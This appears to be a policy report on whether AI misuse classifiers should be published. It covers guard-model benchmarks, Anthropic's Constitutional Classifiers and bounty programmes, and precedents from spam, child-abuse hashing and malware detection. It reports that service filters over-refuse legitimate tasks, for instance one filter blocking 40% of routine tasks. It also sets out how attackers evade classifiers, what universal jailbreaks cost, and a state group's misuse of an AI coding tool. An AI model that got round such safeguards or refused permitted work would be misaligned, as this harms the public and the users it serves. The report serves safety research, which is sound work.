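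The advantage of general models may also disappear when the danger lies in biological data. *BioFirewall* (2026) compares a specialised gate for screening genetic designs with several general models. The gate caught 63% of the hazardous designs with no false positives, while Claude Sonnet 5 caught under 5% of those it agreed to assess. The gate's developers ran this test, and some of the general models declined to assess many of the designs, but the result is consistent with LatchBio's. Unlike a question about building a bomb, a hazardous DNA sequence looks harmless without the right analysis.

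### Tests of cyber misuse

Much of the 2026 work on cyber misuse, including *CyberDualEval* (2026), measures whether chatbots refuse requests, so it provides little evidence about how classifiers perform on their own. Most direct evidence on classifiers comes from developers testing their own products.

The boldest claims concern SingGuard-NSFA, a family of four open classifiers from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. The classifiers are designed to detect attacks on and through AI agents, and one of their five categories of dangerous user input covers requests for malware or help with a cyberattack. In *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), the company reports that its largest model caught 98.6% of risky requests on its own benchmark, compared with 52.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 47.7% for Qwen3Guard.

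Ant Group generated that benchmark with AI models, much as it had generated the training data. Seven models then voted on the labels, and the company discarded any example on which fewer than four agreed. This probably removed many of the dual-use cases that are hardest to judge. On examples adapted from five public datasets, the company's classifiers led the best competitor by 6.6 points of F1, down from 12.2 on its own benchmark.

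False positives increased much more. The published precision and recall imply that the largest model flagged about 4% of harmless requests on Ant Group's own benchmark and about 33% on the public examples. The 33% rate would make it unusable for automatic blocking, although the best competitor's rate was higher, at about 73%.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) offers a more independent comparison, though it covers more than cyber misuse. On harmful tasks that an attacker had split into smaller steps, Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.91 with its standard categories and 0.93 with the benchmark's own list of policies. On prompt injection, its AUC was about 0.80 with either set, while Qwen3Guard's was only 0.63. So although Llama Guard 4 recognised bioweapons poorly, it can separate harmful from harmless material fairly well when the evidence is in plain language.

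Whether a cyber request is legitimate often depends on who owns the target. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three security experts sorted 300 candidate requests into benign, ambiguous and high-risk, and kept only the 150 on which all three agreed. They often disagreed because information about whether the user had permission was missing, and no classifier can recover that information from a text that doesn't contain it. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) studied probes that blocked most of the harmless requests resembling harmful ones, and accordingly points to authenticated evidence of the user's role and authorisation. A lab that verifies its customers has such evidence but can't publish it with the classifier's weights.

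### Which part of a classifier is scarce

If a general model with a one-line prompt can match a specialised product, publishing another set of weights adds less than it seems to. Small developers can already download capable general models. They mostly lack a detailed policy, examples labelled by experts, and a good way to test the resulting classifier.

Mistral's experiments support this view. The general model underlying Shieldstral caught no violations before safety training, according to the technical report *Shieldstral* (2026). Training on public moderation data raised F1 to 61.1% on a test of unfamiliar policies. Adding AI-generated examples, in which similar texts break one rule but not a closely related one, raised it to 84.4%. The final version scored 91.3% on a separate test, close to the 94.1% of the far larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Mistral concludes that a small model can beat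 much larger ones "if the data is right".

But most of the 54.1 million training examples came from public collections on topics such as toxicity, hate speech and jailbreaks. Weapons of mass destruction are one of 52 categories in the test of unfamiliar policies, and none of the other benchmarks in the report tests expert biology. Mistral had plenty of data, yet its classifier was useless on LatchBio's tasks, so the shortage is specifically of expert data.

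The amount of training data a developer needs depends on how narrow the task is. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports that an input classifier trained on just 300 requests to design toxins and 300 to design harmless proteins cut hazardous responses to 0.5% or less across 32 models. A small developer could build a training set of that size. However, the result covers one kind of request, and a lab that wanted to cover viruses, chemical weapons and laboratory methods would need many such sets.

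For cyber misuse, harmless training examples may be harder to write than harmful ones. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), security experts selected and labeled requests that resemble attacks but aren't, such as a question about how hackers carried out a well-known data breach. Without such examples, a classifier can score well in training by flagging every mention of hacking, then flag harmless requests in use, as happened with LatchBio's disease names.

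Good tests are also scarce. *BioTIER* (2026) describes existing biosecurity benchmarks as often small or narrow, and *RefusalBench* (2026) finds "no shared evidence base" for labs' claims that their newer models wrongly refuse fewer scientific requests. If a lab published its test set, any developer could measure a classifier before relying on it. But publication would also expose the worrying requests in the test set and let developers train on them to inflate their scores. Wintermute and colleagues have released only two of their 107 tasks, and the BELLS team also keeps its full dataset private. A lab could avoid both problems by running other developers' classifiers on its private test set and publishing the scores.

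The weights themselves are still somewhat useful. A small classifier takes less compute to run on every request than a large general model, and developers can build on it. Ant Group added its own small detection layers to Meta's Llama Guard 3 without changing the rest of the model. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* reports that this raised the model's F1 score on Ant Group's main benchmark by 17.6 points. Ant Group needed the weights to do this, but the improvement came from the new training data.

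### What closed services hide

Outsiders found the flaws in published classifiers because they could run them separately and look at their scores, labels and reasoning. They can't do the same with the systems that protect ChatGPT or Claude. The BELLS team, for instance, wanted to test Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers but had no access to them. These scores therefore don't show that published classifiers are worse than private ones.

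Outsiders have limited evidence about how well closed services detect misuse, and what they have is unfavorable. Wintermute and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 16 configurations, and nearly all refused legitimate tasks more often than concealed threats. Configurations that refused more of one also refused more of the other (a correlation of 0.91), which suggests that the services were reacting to alarming vocabulary. Most refusals came from the companies' filters. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%.

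Wintermute and colleagues could tell a filter's block from a refusal by the model, but not whether an input classifier, a probe or an output classifier had caused the block. Each would need a different repair. Uncertainty about the cause also affects comparisons between companies. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on a family of open cyber models, found that attacks succeeded less often against closed models, but could not attribute the difference to the models themselves because their providers' filters were also running.

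LatchBio could have run its test without published weights, using a hosted service that accepted text for each classifier separately and returned a score, a category or an explanation. Work such as Kanwat's retraining of Shieldstral or Ant Group's additions to Llama Guard 3 does require downloading the weights. A lab that kept its weights private could still let outsiders check for the kind of errors LatchBio found if it reported which layer blocked a request and under which rule. Those details would also show attackers which layer to work on, so the lab might share them only with approved testers.

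## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the argument that determined attackers get through

Anthropic published the method behind its misuse classifiers but kept the classifiers themselves private. In early 2025 it explained how it trains the classifiers that guard Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in 2026 it described a second design that needs much less compute. Another company has since used the explanation to build its own classifier. Anthropic also paid people to attack its classifiers and published the results, which makes this case unusually good evidence on whether secrecy is pointless because determined attackers get through anyway.

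### How the method works

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a constitution that lists allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the constitution forbids help with acquiring, producing or spreading the most tightly controlled chemicals. A much longer list sets out what the classifier should allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry or the properties of household products. Sharma and colleagues found the allowed list essential for keeping false positives down.

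Anthropic then turns the lists into training data using a "helpful-only" language model, one it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The model writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removes any refusals. Anthropic creates more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model generate new attacks, and it adds harmless text from contractors so that the classifier learns what ordinary requests look like.

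The input classifier is a smaller or equal-sized version of Claude that Anthropic trains further on these examples. The output classifier has a harder job, because it has to decide whether to stop an answer before the answer is complete. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. Training minimises this quantity:

loss = λ × (text-prediction loss) + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

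Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and pₜ is the estimate of y after t tokens. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. The text-prediction term keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model, and λ sets that term's weight.

During training, pₜ gradually changes from the estimate at token t to the highest estimate so far. This matches how the classifier is used, since a single score above the threshold permanently ends the answer. In about 1% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, the system stopped the answer only after harmful content had appeared.

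### What the first version achieved

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single jailbreak that works across many different harmful requests. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six.

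But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable in a product. Anthropic then trained a more selective version on a smaller model, with rules for chemical weapons only. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the research, gives the results for 10,000 AI-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

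That increase in refusals amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations Anthropic sampled, too few to distinguish from chance. The increase also applies only to the chemical-weapons rules, and people with innocent chemistry questions noticed the refusals more. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic.

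Most of the protection came from the input classifier. On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude with only its safety training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. The system held for five days, then four participants got answers to all eight questions. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's to be borderline universal. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

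### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign that followed further testing. The original system checked the request and the answer separately, which left weaknesses. The new "exchange classifier" checks them together. This was more accurate but used 50% more compute, so Anthropic added a first classifier that needs less compute, screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, a probe does this screening.

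The probe scores each token using a weighted sum of the main model's activations, with weights learned in training. Training averages the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word does not trigger an alarm. It also gives the most weight to the points where the score for harm is highest. The probe can therefore give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful answer, even though the training label covers the whole exchange.

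Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers tested each stage of the redesign in a bounty programme with eight target questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got useful answers to more than five of them, and a universal jailbreak was one that got answers to all eight.

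| System | Added compute (original design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Universal jailbreaks among them | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

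The clearest gain is in compute. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to compute when guarding Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the 2025 version. The company also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but this compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 version's 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the original design refused only 0.073% of live requests, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. Both intermediate designs refused a smaller share of requests than the final one.

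The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the table suggests. If the final system were no better than the original design, and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 198,000 attempts would uncover 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The result favours the new design but isn't conclusive. It can't show that the probe improved on the system just before it, which would have produced about 1.7 vulnerabilities in the same number of attempts. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments partway through the series.

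### What Anthropic kept back and what others rebuilt

Anthropic has never released the weights of either version. Sharma and colleagues published their chemical-weapons rules in full but not the broader rules they used in the bounty programme, and they left out some details of the method "to preserve system security". They did give practical advice, such as how to filter the training data and set thresholds.

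In July 2026 Astroware AI, a company in Delaware, released two input classifiers built on Anthropic's approach. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes them as the first open-weight implementation of that approach. Both are based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. The larger has 4 billion parameters and the smaller has 0.8 billion, which is small enough to check every request with little compute.

Astroware wrote a much broader constitution than Anthropic's, with 29 harmful policies and 17 harmless ones, divided into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, AI models wrote harmful requests and harmless counterparts with similar vocabulary. A request for help with arson, for example, might be paired with a fire investigator's question about accelerants. The pairs are meant to stop the classifier from treating certain words as dangerous in themselves, the mistake LatchBio found when other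 public classifiers refused work on malaria and Ebola.

The same idea helped with languages. An early design translated only the harmful examples, and the resulting classifier flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Astroware corrected this by translating both sides of each pair into 46 languages. The finished data set has about 1.26 million examples.

Astroware reports that the smaller classifier averages an F1 of 90.9% on seven public benchmarks, higher than every open classifier the company tested, including some with 27 billion parameters. It misses 9.5% of harmful prompts and flags 4.3% of harmless ones. The larger version averages an F1 of 92.0% and flags 3.5% of harmless prompts. Astroware attributes most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks.

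These scores are weak evidence of how well the classifier detects expert misuse. The benchmarks mostly cover general moderation, and only four of the 29 harmful policies deal with weapons of mass destruction or hacking. Astroware also modeled the style of its own examples on the training portions of benchmark data, so the test prompts may resemble those examples. Young had already found that other public classifiers did much worse on new prompts than on benchmark ones. LatchBio's biology test, a month after the release, did not include HaloGuard.

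A false-positive rate of 4.3% would also be far too high for automatic blocking on a large service. In the earlier example of 10 million requests, it would produce about 430,000 false alarms. The rate would probably be lower on live traffic, which contains fewer borderline requests than a benchmark does, but Anthropic's 2026 system refused only 0.05% of live requests in total. HaloGuard also has no probe or output classifier, though Astroware plans to add an output classifier.

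HaloGuard appeared 17 months after Anthropic described the method. Publication saved Astroware much of the design work, but the company still had to write its own rules, generate its own data, and decide what counts as harmful in biology or chemistry without help from Anthropic's specialists. The commercial and open models that translated the examples also refused some of the harmful ones, typically 5–20% per language. Anthropic avoids this problem by using a helpful-only model.

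### Skilled attackers and what it costs them

The argument that determined attackers get through anyway usually combines three separate claims: skilled attackers can beat any classifier, publication would make it easier for them, and they can always switch to an open-weight model that has no filter. Each claim has different evidence and different implications for publication.

Skilled attackers with enough time and the right tools do beat the classifiers. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies says his team at the UK AI Security Institute broke the safeguards of every frontier model it tested. He says the team also found attacks on Constitutional Classifiers, which it reported to Anthropic and helped to fix. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table above, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside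 the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Davies adds that attacks now take much more work than before. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, participants who found a universal jailbreak for the original design spent an average of 27 hours. The only universal jailbreak found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The only high-risk vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours and was not universal. These figures exclude the time spent by the many people who tried and found nothing, so the expected time per success is higher.

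The differences between companies are larger still. In July 2026 the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published a ranking of four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), none of the attacks produced a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one would cost at least $14,000. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, less than $300 was enough, and $24 was enough in Grok's weakest subject.

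Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, explained the method in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview. His team ran about 1,500 combinations of mostly well-known jailbreaks against each model, and counted a combination as universal if it drew detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of the questions in a subject. The team left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because it wanted a minimum standard, not the hardest test. The $14,000 figure therefore doesn't mean a skilled attacker would fail after spending that much. The estimates also cover model access but not the attacker's time, and they apply to each company's safeguards as a whole rather than to its classifiers alone.

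Gleave thinks a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. For most of a decade he was convinced that attackers would always have the advantage, but he has changed his mind about misuse that requires detailed help over a long conversation. In those cases, the attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of words without any of the monitors noticing. Gleave is less hopeful about dual-use requests, where the text may give no sign of bad intent.

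Anthropic's tests probably underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do. The company paid out $95,000 in its first bounty programme, or about $20 for each estimated hour of work, and a government could hire better people for longer. In other respects, the tests made success easier than it would be in a real attack. During the week-long public demonstration, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while Anthropic notes that a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration, though in normal operation it could investigate repeat offenders and retrain the classifiers.

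Even an attacker who gets through may not get enough help. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project in which every step must succeed. They assume that an unguarded model gives a 95% chance of success at each step. Based on their best red-teamer, they assume that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail 60% of the time, and half the detail, with only a 50% chance of success, in the other 40%. The average chance per step is then:

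0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

If the chance of completing each step falls from 95% to 77%, the chance of completing ten steps falls from about 60% (0.95¹⁰) to about 7% (0.77¹⁰). For 50 steps, the estimated median reduction is about 100,000-fold. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because a real attacker could ask again after a failure, and a person with some training could fill the gaps. But the compounding effect explains why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks and tolerates some leakage on single questions.

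Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that two jailbreaks cut Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. Labs can't rely on this, because newer Anthropic research cited by Gleave found almost no loss in recent models.

Determined attackers do get through, but breaking a safeguard can take anything from $24 to weeks of expert work. A safeguard that makes attacks that much harder is worth having and keeping strong. The leaderboard also suggests that large developers, not just small ones, could benefit from better classifiers, since the two models that broke cheaply belong to Google and xAI. Both held up well in biology but much less well on chemical weapons and explosives. Gleave takes this as a sign that the companies know how to strengthen their safeguards but haven't done so everywhere.

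### How much publication would help attackers

Publishing the method has probably done Anthropic little harm. The company described the system's architecture to participants in its first bounty programme, so the results already apply to attackers who know the design. Testing the system this way is in the spirit of Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when attackers know how it works.

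Nobody seems to have published a comparable test in which attackers had the weights. *Claudini* attacked gpt-oss-safeguard using the model's weights, but it compared its algorithms with other attacks that also needed the weights, so it doesn't show how much access to the weights helped.

Attackers who practised on a downloaded classifier would not learn whether Claude's answer was correct. Anthropic's grader gave that feedback in the demonstration, and it is more valuable than the classifier's output. Gleave says practising on the live product is also less risky than it sounds, because resellers make it cheap to replace a banned account. If he is right, having the weights would help attackers more by making their search faster and more precise than by letting them practise in private.

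The 2026 design would make partial publication safer than the 2025 one, because outsiders don't have the Claude activations that the probe reads. If Anthropic released the exchange classifier and kept the probe, attackers could reproduce less than half of the final score. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the full system might still catch a text that got past the published part. This is an untested inference from their results. Gleave cautions that a probe reads the same activations that produce the model's refusals, so one attack may defeat both.

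Anthropic could also release the 2025 classifiers now that it has better ones. Small developers would get a system that withstood thousands of hours of attack, although it would cost them more to run than the newer one. But the release could also help attackers, because the old and new classifiers share training methods and probably some training data. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, two separate classifiers agreed with each other more closely than the larger one did with the probe, so attackers might be able to use an old classifier to practice getting past part of the current system.

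### Switching to an open-weight model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier and train it not to refuse. Gleave says that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. He expects that if all American developers adopted the best available safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

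In September 2026, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli gave six models 1,849 human-written prompts covering eight types of cyber attack capability (*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, 2026). They work at Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing to labs and governments and so has an interest in showing that it matters. An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

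Oathout and colleagues conclude that a lab protects no one by refusing to answer basic security questions, since defenders lose the help and attackers go elsewhere. That is persuasive for simple requests, such as how a port scanner works, but less so for advanced ones, because the test measured how often the models gave harmful answers, not how good those answers were. A model that answers 44% of harmful requests may still be a poor substitute for a stronger model that answers 1%. The post also doesn't name the six models and gives a figure for only one open-weight model, so readers can't tell how typical that model is.

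Some attackers who could use open-weight models still choose closed ones. Oathout and colleagues note that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly thirty organisations, and that the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the work. A state-backed group could surely have run an open-weight model instead. Its choice suggests that the better tool justified the effort of getting past the safeguards, or that the safeguards were too weak to deter it.

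Open-weight models weaken the cases for secrecy and for publication equally. People blocked by a secret classifier can get some of the same help from an open-weight model, and a small developer who installs a published classifier may only send misusers to a model without one. A classifier matters most when it guards a capability that open-weight models don't yet have. At present, the leading labs have far more such capabilities than the small services that would download a published classifier, many of which run open-weight models themselves.

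### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to misuse a lab's service. Of these, 900 will spend under 10 hours trying, 80 will spend 10 to 100 hours, and 20 will spend more than 100. The lab's classifier takes 100 hours to beat while secret and 10 hours once published. A second service has no classifier but would install the lab's if it were published. Another 1,000 people, with the same split of hours, want to misuse that service.

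| People who get through | Classifier stays secret | Lab publishes classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's service | 20 | 100 |
| Second service | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total | 1,020 | 200 |

Publishing the classifier lets 80 more people through on the lab's service but stops 900 on the other service. By a simple count, publishing is better, even though it makes the lab's own classifier ten times easier to beat.

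However, the extra 80 are more persistent than the 900, and the lab's model can probably give them better help, so each of them may do more harm. If H is the average harm from one successful misuser on the lab's service, and h is the average on the other, publication reduces total harm only if 900h is greater than 80H, or H is less than 11.25 times h. That is probably true for petty fraud, but for biological weapons H could be hundreds of times h, because a leading model might supply the one step that others can't.

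Adoption matters as much. If only one in ten unprotected services installs the classifier, publication stops 90 people instead of 900, and it does net harm once H exceeds about 1.1 times h. The benefit also shrinks if the second service could already have used a free classifier such as HaloGuard. If the free classifier would have stopped 600 of the 900, the lab's stops only 300 more. If half of those 300 then move to an open-weight model and get what they wanted, the benefit falls to 150 people.

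Attackers also share what they learn, whereas the example assumes that each finds their own way through. Gleave mentions research from Cambridge which found that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak chatbots, and the podcast's notes compare good jailbreaks to undisclosed software flaws, which people hoard and sell. One of the 20 patient attackers could pass a method to the other 980, so the secret classifier would give much less protection than the table suggests until the lab noticed and retrained it. A shared method would harm the published classifier for longer, because every service that had installed it would need the repair.

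The most important number in the example is also the easiest to measure. In its next bounty programme, a lab could give the classifier's weights to one of two equally skilled groups of attackers and compare how many hours each group needs to get past the classifier.

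## What earlier spam, image and malware detectors gained and lost by being published

Labs have published few strong misuse classifiers, so the long-run evidence on publication comes from older detectors. Spam filters, tools that recognise known abuse images, and malware detectors all have public and private versions, some more than two decades old. Nobody set these up as experiments, and the quality of the evidence varies widely.

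### Kerckhoffs's principle and why it fits a classifier badly

Kerckhoffs's principle is to assume that the enemy knows everything about a system except its key. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed it for military ciphers in 1883, and the mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system". In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) describe how the idea spread through computer security. They accept that hiding a design can slow attackers down, but they object to secrecy as the main protection because it creates a false sense of security and keeps out the people who would find the faults.

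A cipher can survive publication because only its key has to stay secret. The key is a short random number, and if it leaks, the owner can generate another in moments, which makes knowledge of the old one worthless. A classifier has no equivalent to the key, because attackers want to know its decision boundary, the line between the inputs it flags and the inputs it passes. That boundary comes from the training data, so a lab has to retrain and retest the classifier to move it. Even then, the new boundary will probably be close to the old one, because the difference between harmful and harmless requests hasn't changed, and many of the old evasions will still work.

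Classifiers make mistakes even when everything about them is secret. One with a recall of 95% misses one harmful item in 20, whereas someone who knows a cipher but not its 128-bit key has to try about 2¹²⁷ keys on average to find the right one. If each rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of passing the classifier, an attacker would have a better than even chance of success after 14 attempts, and a 90% chance after 45. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier may catch every version of a request it recognises well. But the number of attempts still matters, and an attacker with a downloaded copy can make as many as they like.

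Some researchers have tried to add something like a key by making classifiers partly random. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes systems that choose at random from a set of trained classifiers, which made evasion harder in simulated attacks. It also describes a filter that confuses attackers but sacrifices accuracy by giving the right answer only 80% of the time. The paper criticises such methods for relying on obscurity. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) likewise concludes that concealment offers limited protection, because motivated attackers find ways around it.

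For classifiers, then, the principle is a better rule for testing than for publishing. A lab should test how well its classifier works against people who have a copy, since copies can leak. That doesn't mean the lab should hand out copies, and Hall and colleagues say that security by transparency does not require disclosing every detail. They also cite security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is only safer if people study it and the developers fix faults promptly.

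### Email spam

SpamAssassin, a free spam filter first released in 2001, combines written rules, a statistical filter that learns from past mail, and lookups in online lists of known spam sources. Anyone can read its code and rules. Companies can run it on their mail servers, and individuals can run it on a single mailbox. Other developers have also built on it. Rspamd, a faster open filter from 2008, began as a program for reading SpamAssassin's rules. There seems to be no reliable count of how many people either filter protects.

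Large mail providers such as Google and Microsoft keep their filters private, but they also have an advantage that doesn't depend on secrecy. They see the same spam campaign arrive in a huge number of mailboxes, and users report the messages that get through. The providers can then update the filter for everyone at once.

A spammer can run a draft through a private copy of SpamAssassin, see which rules it triggers and reword it. The spammer can also test a large email provider's filter by opening an account and sending it a message, but learns only which folder the message lands in. SpamAssassin should therefore be easier to evade, but how much easier is unknown, because there seems to be no published test in which the same attackers tried to evade both kinds of filter.

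Academic attacks on open filters are easier to find. Spam filters were among the first security tools to use machine learning and so among the first that researchers attacked, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020). It describes a 2011 attack on SpamBayes, an open filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The attack messages contained a whole dictionary. After training on them, the filter rated every word in it as more likely to indicate spam, so it became liable to block ordinary mail. This is weak evidence against publication, because a private filter that learns from strangers' messages could have the same weakness.

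A small mail service that picks the public filter with the best benchmark scores may not get the one that is hardest to evade. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), which uses spam filtering as one of its examples, found that more accurate classifiers are sometimes less secure.

Each administrator has to install SpamAssassin's updates, and there are no good public figures on how quickly those updates reach users. But two parts of the filter don't depend on new releases. The statistical part learns from each site's own mail, so a spammer can't download its word scores. The online lists are updated continually, so even an old copy of the filter can use current information about who is sending spam. A lab could similarly publish a classifier's weights and host a list of the newest jailbreaks for the classifier to check.

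### Known images of child abuse

Online platforms find known child abuse images by computing a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of each image and comparing it with a list of hashes of images already identified as illegal. The tools use perceptual hashes, which change only a little when the image changes a little, so a resized copy should still match.

Microsoft developed PhotoDNA with Dartmouth College in 2009. It offers the tool free, but only to organisations it approves, according to its *PhotoDNA Cloud Service* page. More than 70 organisations, including Facebook and Twitter, ran the original version on their own computers. The Next Web reported that this took substantial time, money and expertise. Microsoft then launched a hosted version that is easier to set up.

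In August 2019, Facebook instead released the code for its own tools, PDQ, which matches photos, and TMK+PDQF, which matches videos. In the announcement, *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, Davis and Rosen (2019) hoped that small developers and non-profits would use the tools to find abusive content, and that companies could exchange hashes more easily. Facebook published the method for computing hashes while continuing to share the hashes of harmful content with industry partners.

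PhotoDNA, the restricted tool, has spread further than PDQ, the open one. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual abuse, surveys its members each year. In 2021, 86% of them used PhotoDNA and 9% used Facebook's tools, according to its *TC Transparency Report 2021*. Its *Annual transparency report 2025* lists 37 PhotoDNA users among 57 companies, compared with 13 for PDQ and 21 for Safer Hash, a tool from the child-safety organisation Thorn. PhotoDNA's ten-year head start probably explains much of the gap. The survey also covers only members, so it would miss a small forum that downloaded PDQ. Still, vetting did not prevent wide adoption, and the Tech Coalition now sublicenses PhotoDNA so that companies can get it sooner.

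Facebook's video tool has seen limited uptake. A new tool can't use lists of hashes computed in a different format, which is one obstacle to adoption. To solve this for video, the Tech Coalition runs a project with Meta, Google, Thorn and the US reporting centre for child exploitation. By the end of 2025 the project had hashed more than 784,000 known videos so that companies with different tools could match against the same database.

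Evidence on evasion comes from laboratory tests. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether slightly altered versions of 100 ordinary images would escape a match. With a limited number of tries, the best attack succeeded 92% of the time against PhotoDNA and 1% of the time against PDQ. The researchers call both tools notably robust, which is hard to reconcile with the 92%. PhotoDNA's restricted access had not made it the stronger of the two.

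But the test doesn't show what PDQ lost by being open, because the attacks used only each tool's output, not its inner workings. An earlier study that allowed far more tries, as a published tool does, reached 73% against PDQ. No public figures seem to exist on how often offenders evade either tool.

Restricting access doesn't guarantee secrecy either. PhotoDNA's users sign non-disclosure agreements, yet Madden and colleagues ran a version of it. They also note that the weights of the first version of NeuralHash, a similar tool Apple announced in 2021, became public. Apple has since changed the algorithm.

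Updates to the list of known images are easy to distribute. Once a platform fetches a new hash, it can block that image without changing any software, though the available reports don't say how long this usually takes. Fixing the hashing method would be much slower, because someone would have to recompute the hash of every known image and every platform would have to switch to the new method.

### Malware

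YARA is a language for writing rules that detect malware. A rule lists pieces of text or code to look for in a file and states which combinations count as a match. Security companies publish some of their rules while keeping other detection methods, including machine-learning models, private. *Living off the Analyst* (2024) lists public rule collections from Elastic, Mandiant, ReversingLabs and ESET, among others.

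Malware detection is the best measured of the three cases, at least for publicly shared rules. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) collected 8.4 million rules from 1,853 public code repositories on GitHub. Only about 94,400 were distinct, and the rest were copies or near-copies. Ten rule authors accounted for 80% of adoption.

People mostly share YARA rules by copying files, so when an author corrects a rule, the copies elsewhere keep the mistake. Half of the repositories had gone at least 782 days without an update. Rules took a median of 4.2 years to reach the repositories that copied them, while curated feeds from security companies had no delay. But the study counts a delay of several years if someone opens a repository today and fills it with rules from 2020, even though nobody was waiting for those rules. And a company that writes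 its own rules has them from the first day, so its feed shows no delay. The 782-day figure is better evidence that many public collections are closer to archives than to live defences.

The study also measured how long it took for a public rule to appear after each of 14 kinds of malware became publicly known. These are six of them:

| Malware | Days until the first public rule |
|---|---|
| WannaCry | 0 |
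| Sunburst | 2 |
| BlackCat | 79 |
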